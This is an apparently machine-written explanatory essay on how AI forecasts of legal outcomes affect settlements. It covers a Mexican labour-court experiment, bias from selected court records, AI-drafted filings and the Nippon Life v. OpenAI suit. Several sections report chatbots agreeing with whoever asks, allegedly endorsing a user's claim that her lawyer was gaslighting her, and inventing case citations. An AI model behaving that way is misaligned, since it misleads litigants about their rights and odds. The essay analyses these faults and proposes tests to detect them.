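The first version of the model, which the researchers called a calculator, learned from 2,158 lawsuits filed in 2011 and 2012 that had ended by December 2015. Judges had decided only 55 of these, so the researchers added 241 older judgments. A later version used 5,005 finished cases from five divisions of the court. The inputs came from the worker's initial filing and included wages, hours, length of employment, the claims, and whether the lawyer was private or public. The researchers tried several methods, from ordinary regression to random forests, and chose the ones whose predictions correlated best with the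 results. A high correlation does not guarantee calibrated odds, because predictions that were all double the actual results would still correlate perfectly with them.

Unlike most American data, these records cover settlements and the amounts paid. Employers almost always register a settlement with the court so that the worker cannot continue the case. The model could therefore treat settlement as one of five possible outcomes. The other four were a judgment that brought the worker money, a judgment that did not, the worker dropping the case, and the case expiring through inactivity.

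On one sample forecast, the worker had a 65% chance of a settlement averaging 26,052 pesos and a 3% chance of a judgment that would bring her 50,925 pesos. The other outcomes paid nothing. The sheet listed her expected total as 18,699 pesos, less than half of the legal minimum. That total is a poor guide for a worker who already has a settlement offer, because it includes the chance of settling. Among cases like hers that did not settle, the same figures imply an average of about 5,000 pesos. That average could be too low for her if the workers who never settled had weaker claims than hers.

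The records also left out the lawsuits that were still open, about 29% of those filed in 2011 and 2012, so the model was not trained on them. Most settlements happen within two years of filing, so this hardly affected the predicted settlement amounts. But it inflated the share of cases that settle, which was 63% among the finished cases in the later data and around 55% once the researchers allowed for the open ones. Sadka and colleagues warned the parties about the missing cases. They also compared 956 open cases with the finished ones and found them very similar on recorded features, but that comparison cannot rule out differences in the strength of the evidence, which the model did not measure.

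### More settlements, but only when the worker was there

The experiment had three phases. In the first, the researchers randomly chose which of 636 ongoing cases would get a forecast. The second covered 1,096 cases at their first hearing, and the researchers randomly chose the days on which to give forecasts. On those days, everyone present got a printed sheet and about five minutes of explanation. The third covered 1,929 dismissed workers who had come to the court for information before suing, and the researchers again randomized by day.

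The table shows how many cases in the first two phases settled on the day of the hearing. The figures for cases with a forecast include those in which nobody accepted one, so they measure the effect of offering a forecast.

| Cases | Settled without a forecast | Settled with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 6% | 11% |
| Second phase | 17% | 20% |
| Both phases, worker present | 23% | 38% |
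| Both phases, worker absent | 11% | 13% |

In their 2024 article, Sadka and colleagues describe the effect as nearly doubling settlement rates. That fits the first phase, but the increase in the second phase was proportionally much smaller and could be due to chance.

The second-phase forecasts were also less neutral, because each side got the figure most likely to make it settle. Workers saw how often people like them got nothing from a judgment, and employers saw how much successful workers collected. In the first phase both sides received the same sheet, so selective presentation cannot explain the first-phase result. A leaflet that only advertised the court's free conciliation service had no effect on settlement.

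Workers attended only 18% of hearings, and forecasts had almost no effect when the worker was absent. The worker's lawyer was usually there, so it seems that lawyers either didn't pass on the forecast or failed to persuade their clients. A private lawyer typically takes 30% of whatever the worker recovers but can spread the risk over dozens of cases, while a worker who has just lost her job has only one case and may need the money now. The forecasts' effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, although there were too few cases with public lawyers to say much about them.

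Workers who attend might be more willing to settle. The court assigned hearing times at random, and workers came more often to the earliest and latest slots, so the researchers used hearing times to adjust for this possible difference. The correction barely changed the result.

Lawyers may also ignore forecasts. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues gave public defenders software that predicted criminal sentences. The defenders had said they were interested, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

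### What the workers received

About three and a half years later, 48% of the Mexican cases with forecasts had settled, compared with 41% of those without. Workers had lost in court in 20% of the cases with forecasts and 27% of those without. The forecasts seem to have led to settlements in many cases that workers would otherwise have lost.

This comparison probably exaggerates the lasting effect. About 71% of the cases with forecasts came from the second phase, compared with about half of the cases without forecasts, and the second-phase cases were at an earlier stage. After adjustment for the court division, forecasts raised long-run settlement by about nine percentage points when the worker had been present, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and lowered it by about two points when she had been absent. Because so few workers were present, the overall effect was close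 to zero. Sadka and colleagues emphasise instead that the gap between these two effects lasted, falling only from 13 to 11 points.

To compare payouts, the researchers subtracted private lawyers' fees and discounted later payments by 50% a year, the median rate in their survey of plaintiffs. The average payout did not change significantly. However, workers who were present did significantly better on a scale that gives more weight to the difference between nothing and a modest sum than to changes in large awards. The forecasts seem to have replaced some losses with small settlements and perhaps some large awards with smaller ones. That is probably a good trade for someone who cannot pay her bills, but the results do not show that the settlements were worth more on average than the judgments they replaced.

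The comparison somewhat overstates the value of judgments relative to settlements, because it counts judgments at the amount the judge ordered. In 17 cases where workers had won and collected something, they had received 52% of that amount on average.

In the third phase, some workers received a forecast directly, before any lawyer could filter it. Among workers without a forecast, 39% settled before suing, and a forecast raised this share by about six percentage points. Two months later, workers who had received a forecast were seven percentage points less likely to report lacking money for food.

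### Who buys a forecast and who shows it

The Mexican researchers gave their forecasts away for free, but in most disputes, one side might buy a forecast and then decide whether to show it to the other. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models this choice for a forecast that is always right. A plaintiff who learns that she will win shows the forecast to the defendant. If she doesn't show it, the defendant, who knows that she bought it, concludes that she will lose. Both sides learn the result either way.

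Return to the $100,000 claim with a 40% chance of winning, which settled for $55,000 when a trial would cost the plaintiff $20,000 and the defendant $50,000. The general formula for that midpoint is

$$t = pJ + \frac{C_d - C_p}{2}$$

If a forecast shows that the plaintiff will win, $p$ becomes 1 and they settle at $115,000. The defendant agrees because losing at trial would cost him $150,000. If it shows that she will lose, she drops the case and gets nothing. On average, she gets 40% of $115,000, or $46,000. The forecast therefore costs her $9,000 on average and saves the defendant the same amount. In general, the most he would pay for it is

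$$v_d = \frac{(1-p)(C_d - C_p)}{2}$$

This is negative if the plaintiff has the higher trial costs, and then she is the one who would pay for a forecast.

But both sides can do better by settling before anyone pays for the forecast. If it costs $5,000 and the defendant would otherwise buy it, he expects to spend $51,000 in total and the plaintiff expects to get $46,000. They settle halfway, at $48,500. The forecast's availability has reduced the settlement by $6,500, even though nobody bought it. Gans suggests that companies would therefore do better to sell subscriptions than forecasts for single cases.

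In the model, parties who disagree about the odds buy forecasts because each side expects the forecast to prove it right. Once one side buys a forecast, the disagreement disappears and they settle, even if they would otherwise have gone to trial.

When forecasts are free, one side can infer much less from the other's failure to share one. An employer cannot tell whether a worker has asked a chatbot about her case, and she could ask five chatbots and show only the most favourable answer. The forecasts the other side sees would then be a selected sample too.

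### When both sides trust the same wrong forecast

A forecast does not have to be right to produce a settlement. In the standard model of settlement, which *AI and the law* (2024) also uses, two sides who adopt the same forecast, $\hat p$, can settle at any amount from

$$\hat pJ - C_p \quad \text{to} \quad \hat pJ + C_d$$

The width of this range is $C_p + C_d$ whatever the forecast, so the two sides can settle as easily on inaccurate odds as on accurate ones. Each percentage point of error in the forecast moves the whole range up or down by 1% of the damages.

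The overtime system described earlier gave every worker a 42% chance of winning, but courts would have found for 60% of them. If each claim is worth $10,000 and the two sides have equal costs and bargaining power, they will settle at $4,200 instead of $6,000. Across 100 claims, workers lose $180,000. The forecast can lower settlements even if only the worker believes it, because an employer who knows about a damaging email has no reason to correct it.

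Verdicts can reveal that an advisor is too optimistic for plaintiffs only if defendants distrust it and refuse to pay. If defendants also trust it, they overpay to settle, and the case never reaches a verdict that could show the error. Settlement records may not reveal it either, because a developer who checked them would find payments clustered around $4,200, as the system predicted. A new model trained on those payments would learn the same wrong price.

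The Mexican evidence suggests that people do not adopt forecasts so completely. In the third phase, workers initially gave themselves an 89% chance of winning, and seeing the forecast lowered this by only six percentage points. In the earlier phases, 29% of settlements with a forecast were within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% of those without. The calculator therefore had at most a modest effect on settlement amounts. The experiment did not test whether the calculator's judgment odds were right for the cases that settled, so it cannot show whether any change in those amounts corrected an error or introduced one.

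### How forecasts change the next record

Even a forecast that starts out accurate can damage the data used for the next one. In the earlier example, only defendants know which half of the claims have an 80% chance of winning and which half have a 20% chance. Suppose 100 workers have such claims, each worth $10,000, and a trial costs each side $1,000. An advisor trained on a fair mix of older cases correctly gives the group a 50% chance, and the workers trust it.

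| | Forecast | What happens | Plaintiff win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | The 50 strong claims settle for $5,000 each; the 50 weak ones go to trial | 20% |
| Second year | 20% | All 100 claims settle for $2,000 each | No trials |

In the first year, as in the earlier example, only employers facing strong claims pay. The other workers go to trial because they expect to net $4,000 there, while a trial would cost an employer facing a weak claim only $3,000. The developer then retrains the system on that year's judgments, and its forecast falls to 20%. Workers will now accept $2,000, and every employer will pay it. The average claim is still worth $5,000 in court, but because every case settles, there are no new judgments to show this.

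In the example, workers trust the forecast even after an employer's refusal gives them reason to doubt it, and the developer uses only the newest judgments. The decline would be slower if workers were more careful or the developer also used older judgments. A developer could withhold forecasts from randomly chosen users, as the Mexican researchers did, and compare the two groups' outcomes. This would show how the forecasts were changing settlements, although many claims in the group without forecasts would still settle.

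Lawyers' choices of clients can create another feedback loop. Suppose a lawyer wins often because she accepts only strong cases, and a model learns to give higher odds whenever her name appears. If she then relies on the model to choose clients, it may give weak cases high odds because she is considering them, and her record will get worse as she accepts them.

Forecasts could also affect which legal questions courts get to answer. Suppose a warehouse worker wants overtime for hours when a scheduling app kept her on call, and no court has ever accepted such a claim. A model trained on past decisions will probably give her poor odds. If every lawyer who works for a share of the winnings then turns her away, no judge will consider the argument, and the next model's training data will again contain no successful examples. In common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law through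 individual cases, this could make the law harder to change. Forecasts could also make the law easier to change if lawyers used them to find promising kinds of claim they had overlooked.

Judges might consult forecasts too. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, a talk about research on how forecasts affect settlements, Niblett (2025) described the effect of judges' use of AI on legal outcomes as underexplored. Niblett co-founded Blue J, which sells AI tools to tax and legal professionals. If a judge relied on the same forecast as the parties, even the outcome of a trial would no longer be an independent check on the odds.

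## AI legal advice in use

The Mexican researchers knew which litigants had received a forecast, but in ordinary disputes nobody records who asked a chatbot what. The evidence on AI legal advice in 2026 therefore comes mainly from court filings that look machine-written, lawyers' accounts of their clients, and one lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Many people clearly use AI in their disputes, but there is much less evidence about what odds it gives them or whether those odds are right.

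### Signs of AI in court filings

More than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI-assisted writing, up from near zero in 2022. The 2026 figure comes from a Stanford study, *Detection Objection*, which KQED covered in November 2026 in *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. The 2022 figure comes from the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

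Ordinary AI detectors work badly on legal writing, which has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit), depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found citations to nonexistent cases, an almost certain sign of AI use. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like those filings than like ones written before ChatGPT.

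Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which criticises an earlier study of court filings, points out that AI-text detectors disproportionately flag people who are not native English speakers. That could inflate the estimate of AI use in any one year, but it can hardly explain a rise from near zero unless the mix of people who sue changed just as fast. Undercounting may be the bigger problem, since in one test the response cites, paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. People who check their citations may also leave fewer traces than the careless users whose filings served as the model for detection.

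*Pro Se Automation* examined about 4.6 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits. The share filed by people without a lawyer ("pro se") rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If lawyers filed as many suits as before, the number of pro se suits rose by over 60%.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for three features of AI prose in federal complaints: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints had these features before chatbots existed. After subtracting that baseline, the researchers found a net increase of 13.9% among complaints that did not use a standard form and 4.3% among those that did.

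These studies all measure drafting rather than advice. A worker may decide on her own to sue and use a chatbot only for the wording. Another may accept a settlement offer after asking a chatbot about it, leaving no AI-written document in any court. The growth in self-represented suits does not show that chatbots encourage bad claims, since many people with good claims could never afford a lawyer.

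A rise in self-representation could change the records that future AI advisors learn from. Suppose plaintiffs with lawyers win 30% of their suits and plaintiffs without them win 5%. If the self-represented share rises from 11% to 16.8%, the overall win rate falls from 27.3% to 25.8%, although nobody's chances have changed. The drop would be larger in the types of case where self-representation grows most.

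### What lawyers say about settlement talks

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* said that clients' use of AI makes cases harder to resolve. In their experience, it gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces wrong or irrelevant case law and makes clients second-guess their lawyers. An employment lawyer says in Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (2026), "ChatGPT is telling them 'You got a killer case.'" A practitioner writing in Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) describes clients who arrive with their expectations already formed and judge the lawyer's advice against them.

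These accounts agree, but lawyers see a selected sample of chatbot users. Someone whose chatbot calls her claim hopeless will probably never hire a lawyer, and someone who accepts a fair offer on a chatbot's advice gives nobody a reason to complain. If a chatbot overrated 50 people's claims and underrated another 50, and only the people with overrated claims saw lawyers, the lawyers would report that chatbots are too optimistic. Lawyers also have a financial stake, since clients who rely on AI may pay for fewer hours.

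The accounts also don't establish how optimistic clients would be without chatbots. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, blames ChatGPT for inflating settlement values, but adds that employees without lawyers "have always had unreasonable settlement expectations". The American students and litigators and the Mexican workers in the earlier studies were too optimistic without using chatbots. To show that chatbots have increased overoptimism, researchers would need to compare similar clients who did and did not use one.

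Fisher Phillips also describes a judge who persuaded a self-represented plaintiff to settle for what the firm considered an unusual amount for someone without a lawyer. The plaintiff may have done well, though the firm presents the settlement as a problem. Professional-looking filings make a case more expensive to defend, and in the earlier example, raising the defendant's trial costs by $30,000 raised the likely settlement by $15,000. A larger payment therefore doesn't suggest that the plaintiff had the wrong odds.

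### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The most detailed account of AI advice about a settlement comes from an insurer that had to defend the lawsuits that followed. Courts have not yet tested most of the insurer's account.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer, Nippon Life (2026), says in its complaint against OpenAI that it approved her claim for hand and elbow problems in 2019 and ended the payments in November 2021. She sued in December 2022, and the two sides signed a settlement on January 2, 2024. Nippon Life paid her an undisclosed sum, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

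A year later, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that errors or missing documents might have affected the settlement. He disagreed and told her that nobody could reopen the case. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT concluded he was. It alleges that she then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. In the motion, she argued that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only later.

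The judge denied the motion on February 13, 2025, finding the settlement valid and writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then Dela Torre had begun a second suit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 21 further motions in the first case and 44 motions and similar papers in the second, and alleges that she drafted all of them with ChatGPT. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, but Nippon says no case with that name exists at that citation.

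Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers, says that Nippon successfully defended both suits. However, the order Nippon quotes, which rejected Dela Torre's attempt to undo the settlement, comes from the first suit.

Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. It accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her to abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

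In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), the company argued that ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, and that users agree not to rely on its output as a substitute for professional advice.

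In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) sees a tension in this defence, because OpenAI also says that ChatGPT "advances access to justice". Nippon replied that a company is responsible for the tool it makes. Kalish notes that Nippon relied on an old Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 statute on corporations that provide legal services seems a more obvious fit. The case was still pending in October 2026. A decision to let it proceed would not establish what ChatGPT wrote, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

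Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre because OpenAI had programmed it to keep users engaged. Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT gave her odds of winning. The absence of settlements from court records probably does not explain the advice she allegedly received, because she had already settled and the question was whether a court would undo the agreement. If Nippon's account is right, the lawyer's reply, which ChatGPT had been given, contained the correct answer.

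### Where valuation tools get their settlements

Some commercial tools estimate what a case is worth. *AI and mediation*, a Jax Daily Record commentary on using AI in negotiation, describes platforms that analyse "thousands of verdicts and settlements in similar cases" and recommends them to keep clients from being overconfident. As a commentary, it is weak evidence of what any particular company's data contain.

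Adding settlements to verdicts should help, but only if the recorded settlements are reasonably typical. Suppose 90 similar claims settle for $20,000 each and ten settle for $200,000 each, an average of $38,000. If lawyers report all ten of the large settlements to a database but only nine of the small ones, the database average is about $115,000. A client who saw that figure might turn down a good offer, even though the tool included settlements as its seller promised.

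An insurer's closed files would avoid this problem because they include the small payments too, but they would reflect how that one insurer bargains. A buyer therefore needs to ask how the vendor obtained its settlement data, what share of all settlements the data cover, and whether claims that plaintiffs dropped count as zero.

### Asking a chatbot for a number

A story in the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* suggests that a chatbot can also help people settle. The mediator Myer Sankary was handling a dispute over a broken lease in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT what to propose, and it suggested $275,000. He did not reveal the number, but the two sides agreed to accept it if they could not reach a deal themselves. They went back to negotiating and settled at $270,000.

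ChatGPT's figure of $275,000 was close to the $270,000 the two sides agreed on, but it was also exactly half of what the landlord wanted, so ChatGPT may have weighed the evidence or simply halved the claim. Neither side knew the figure, so it cannot have directly influenced the amount they agreed on. The prospect of being bound by an unknown figure seems to have restarted the talks, and a sealed figure from a respected lawyer might have done the same.

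Researchers could properly test a chatbot's legal advice by giving it many disputes with known facts, asking for the odds and whether to accept a given offer, and comparing its answers with an independent standard. The tests on the US Supreme Court and on Japanese financial complaints came closest, but they covered predictions of how cases would end, not advice on whether a party should take an offer. Stanford HAI describes a proposal by Ho and coauthors for targeted benchmarks, which might cover areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to turn to consumer chatbots.

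None of these tests or reports isolates how selection effects in court records change the odds a chatbot gives. This is a serious gap because several other faults can produce the same bad advice.

### Different faults, same bad advice

If a chatbot gives a worker a 65% chance of winning when the true chance is 40%, the cases behind its answer may be unrepresentative. Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* argues that AI content often draws on high settlements and verdicts that made headlines, so injured people may reject fair offers. This explanation is plausible, but it is a commentator's view rather than a measurement.

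The chatbot may instead be agreeing with its user. A federal judge in Connecticut warned lawyers that generative AI "aims to please", according to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*. Or the worker may have left out facts that hurt her case, perhaps because she doesn't know them. Finally, the chatbot may have relied on a case that does not exist. By April 2026, Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 court cases involving AI errors, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

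These faults affect settlement in different ways. In the table, a claim is worth $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 40%.

| Fault | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Least she will accept | Most he will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| The chatbot agrees with whoever asks | 65% | 15% | $55,000 | $25,000 |
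| Both sides trust judgments that omit strong claims | 15% | 15% | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Only the plaintiff trusts headline verdicts | 65% | 40% | $55,000 | $50,000 |

A chatbot that agrees with each side pushes their estimates apart and prevents a settlement. The same happens if each side types in its own version of events. If both sides get the same wrong odds from the same court records, they can still settle, but for the wrong amount. The lawyers' reports that AI obstructs settlement therefore fit a chatbot that agrees with its users or is given one-sided facts somewhat better than an error both sides share. The reports would also fit selected court records if only the plaintiff relied on those records, as in the last row.

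If both sides made the same error, fewer people would also complain about it. A worker who settles for $15,000 when her claim was worth $40,000 may be satisfied with her chatbot, and the employer's lawyer has no reason to complain. If selected records do lead to low settlements, accounts of failed negotiations are unlikely to reveal them.

### How to tell the faults apart

False citations are the easiest fault to find because anyone with a legal database can look them up. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) provides 1,300 examples for testing software that checks citations automatically. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from real appeal briefs with errors inserted. The briefs all date from before 2022, so the originals were unlikely to contain AI text.

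A false citation may not have caused the bad odds, though. The chatbot could have produced the 65% first and then invented a case to support it. To test this, a researcher could replace the false case with real ones and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer is still 65%, the error has another source. The false case can do harm either way. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) mentions a Missouri appeals court that penalised a self-represented litigant $10,000 over invented case law.

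To test whether the chatbot tends to agree with the user, a researcher could give it the same file in three separate conversations, as the worker, the employer and a neutral third party. If it puts the worker's chance of winning at 65% when she asks and 15% when the employer asks, it is favouring whoever asks. Selected records would instead produce the same wrong number in all three conversations. In the Dela Torre case, the researcher could upload the lawyer's email and ask, as the lawyer, whether the reply was fair.

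The researcher would also have to keep the retrieved cases the same. A worker who asks for decisions that support her claim may get a one-sided set even from a complete database, and an employer who asks for decisions against it will get a different set. The two would then receive different odds even from a chatbot with no tendency to flatter.

Testing for one-sided facts requires many disputes. In a single case, the employer's documents might properly lower the odds from 65% to 30%, because they contain something new. Across a random sample, however, calibrated odds should stay the same on average:

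$$E[P(\text{win}\mid\text{full file})] = E[P(\text{win}\mid\text{worker's account})]$$

Calibrated odds based on a worker's account already allow for what employers usually say in reply. When the full file arrives, the odds will fall for some workers and rise for others whose employer's answer is weaker than usual, but the average should stay about the same. If the average falls from 65% to 45% across 200 disputes, the chatbot has been treating each worker's account as the whole case.

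Bias from selected court records is the hardest fault to detect, since a chatbot could pass all of these checks and still give the wrong odds. To test for it, a researcher needs settled cases whose merits someone has judged, such as insurance files assessed by doctors or retired judges. The researcher should give the chatbot only what the plaintiff knew at the start of the case.

In the earlier example of overtime claims that all looked alike at the start, an advisor that gives everyone 42%, the win rate in the decided cases, has the error that selected records would produce. An advisor that gives everyone 60%, the rate for all the claims, is correct but will look worse when tested on judgments. The researcher should compare the average forecast with the rate for all claims. Checking only the settled claims would also be misleading, because the correct 60% is 18 points too low for them.

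A low average could still come from another fault, such as misreading the statute. To test whether the records cause the error, the researcher can change only the records. A retrieval system could answer the same questions twice, first with a database of judgments and then with one that also contains the reviewed settlement files in their true proportion. If its average moves from 42% towards 60%, the missing cases explain at least part of the error. This test is practical for a retrieval system or a statistical model. For a general chatbot that answers from its training text, only the developer could run it, and retraining a large model would be expensive.
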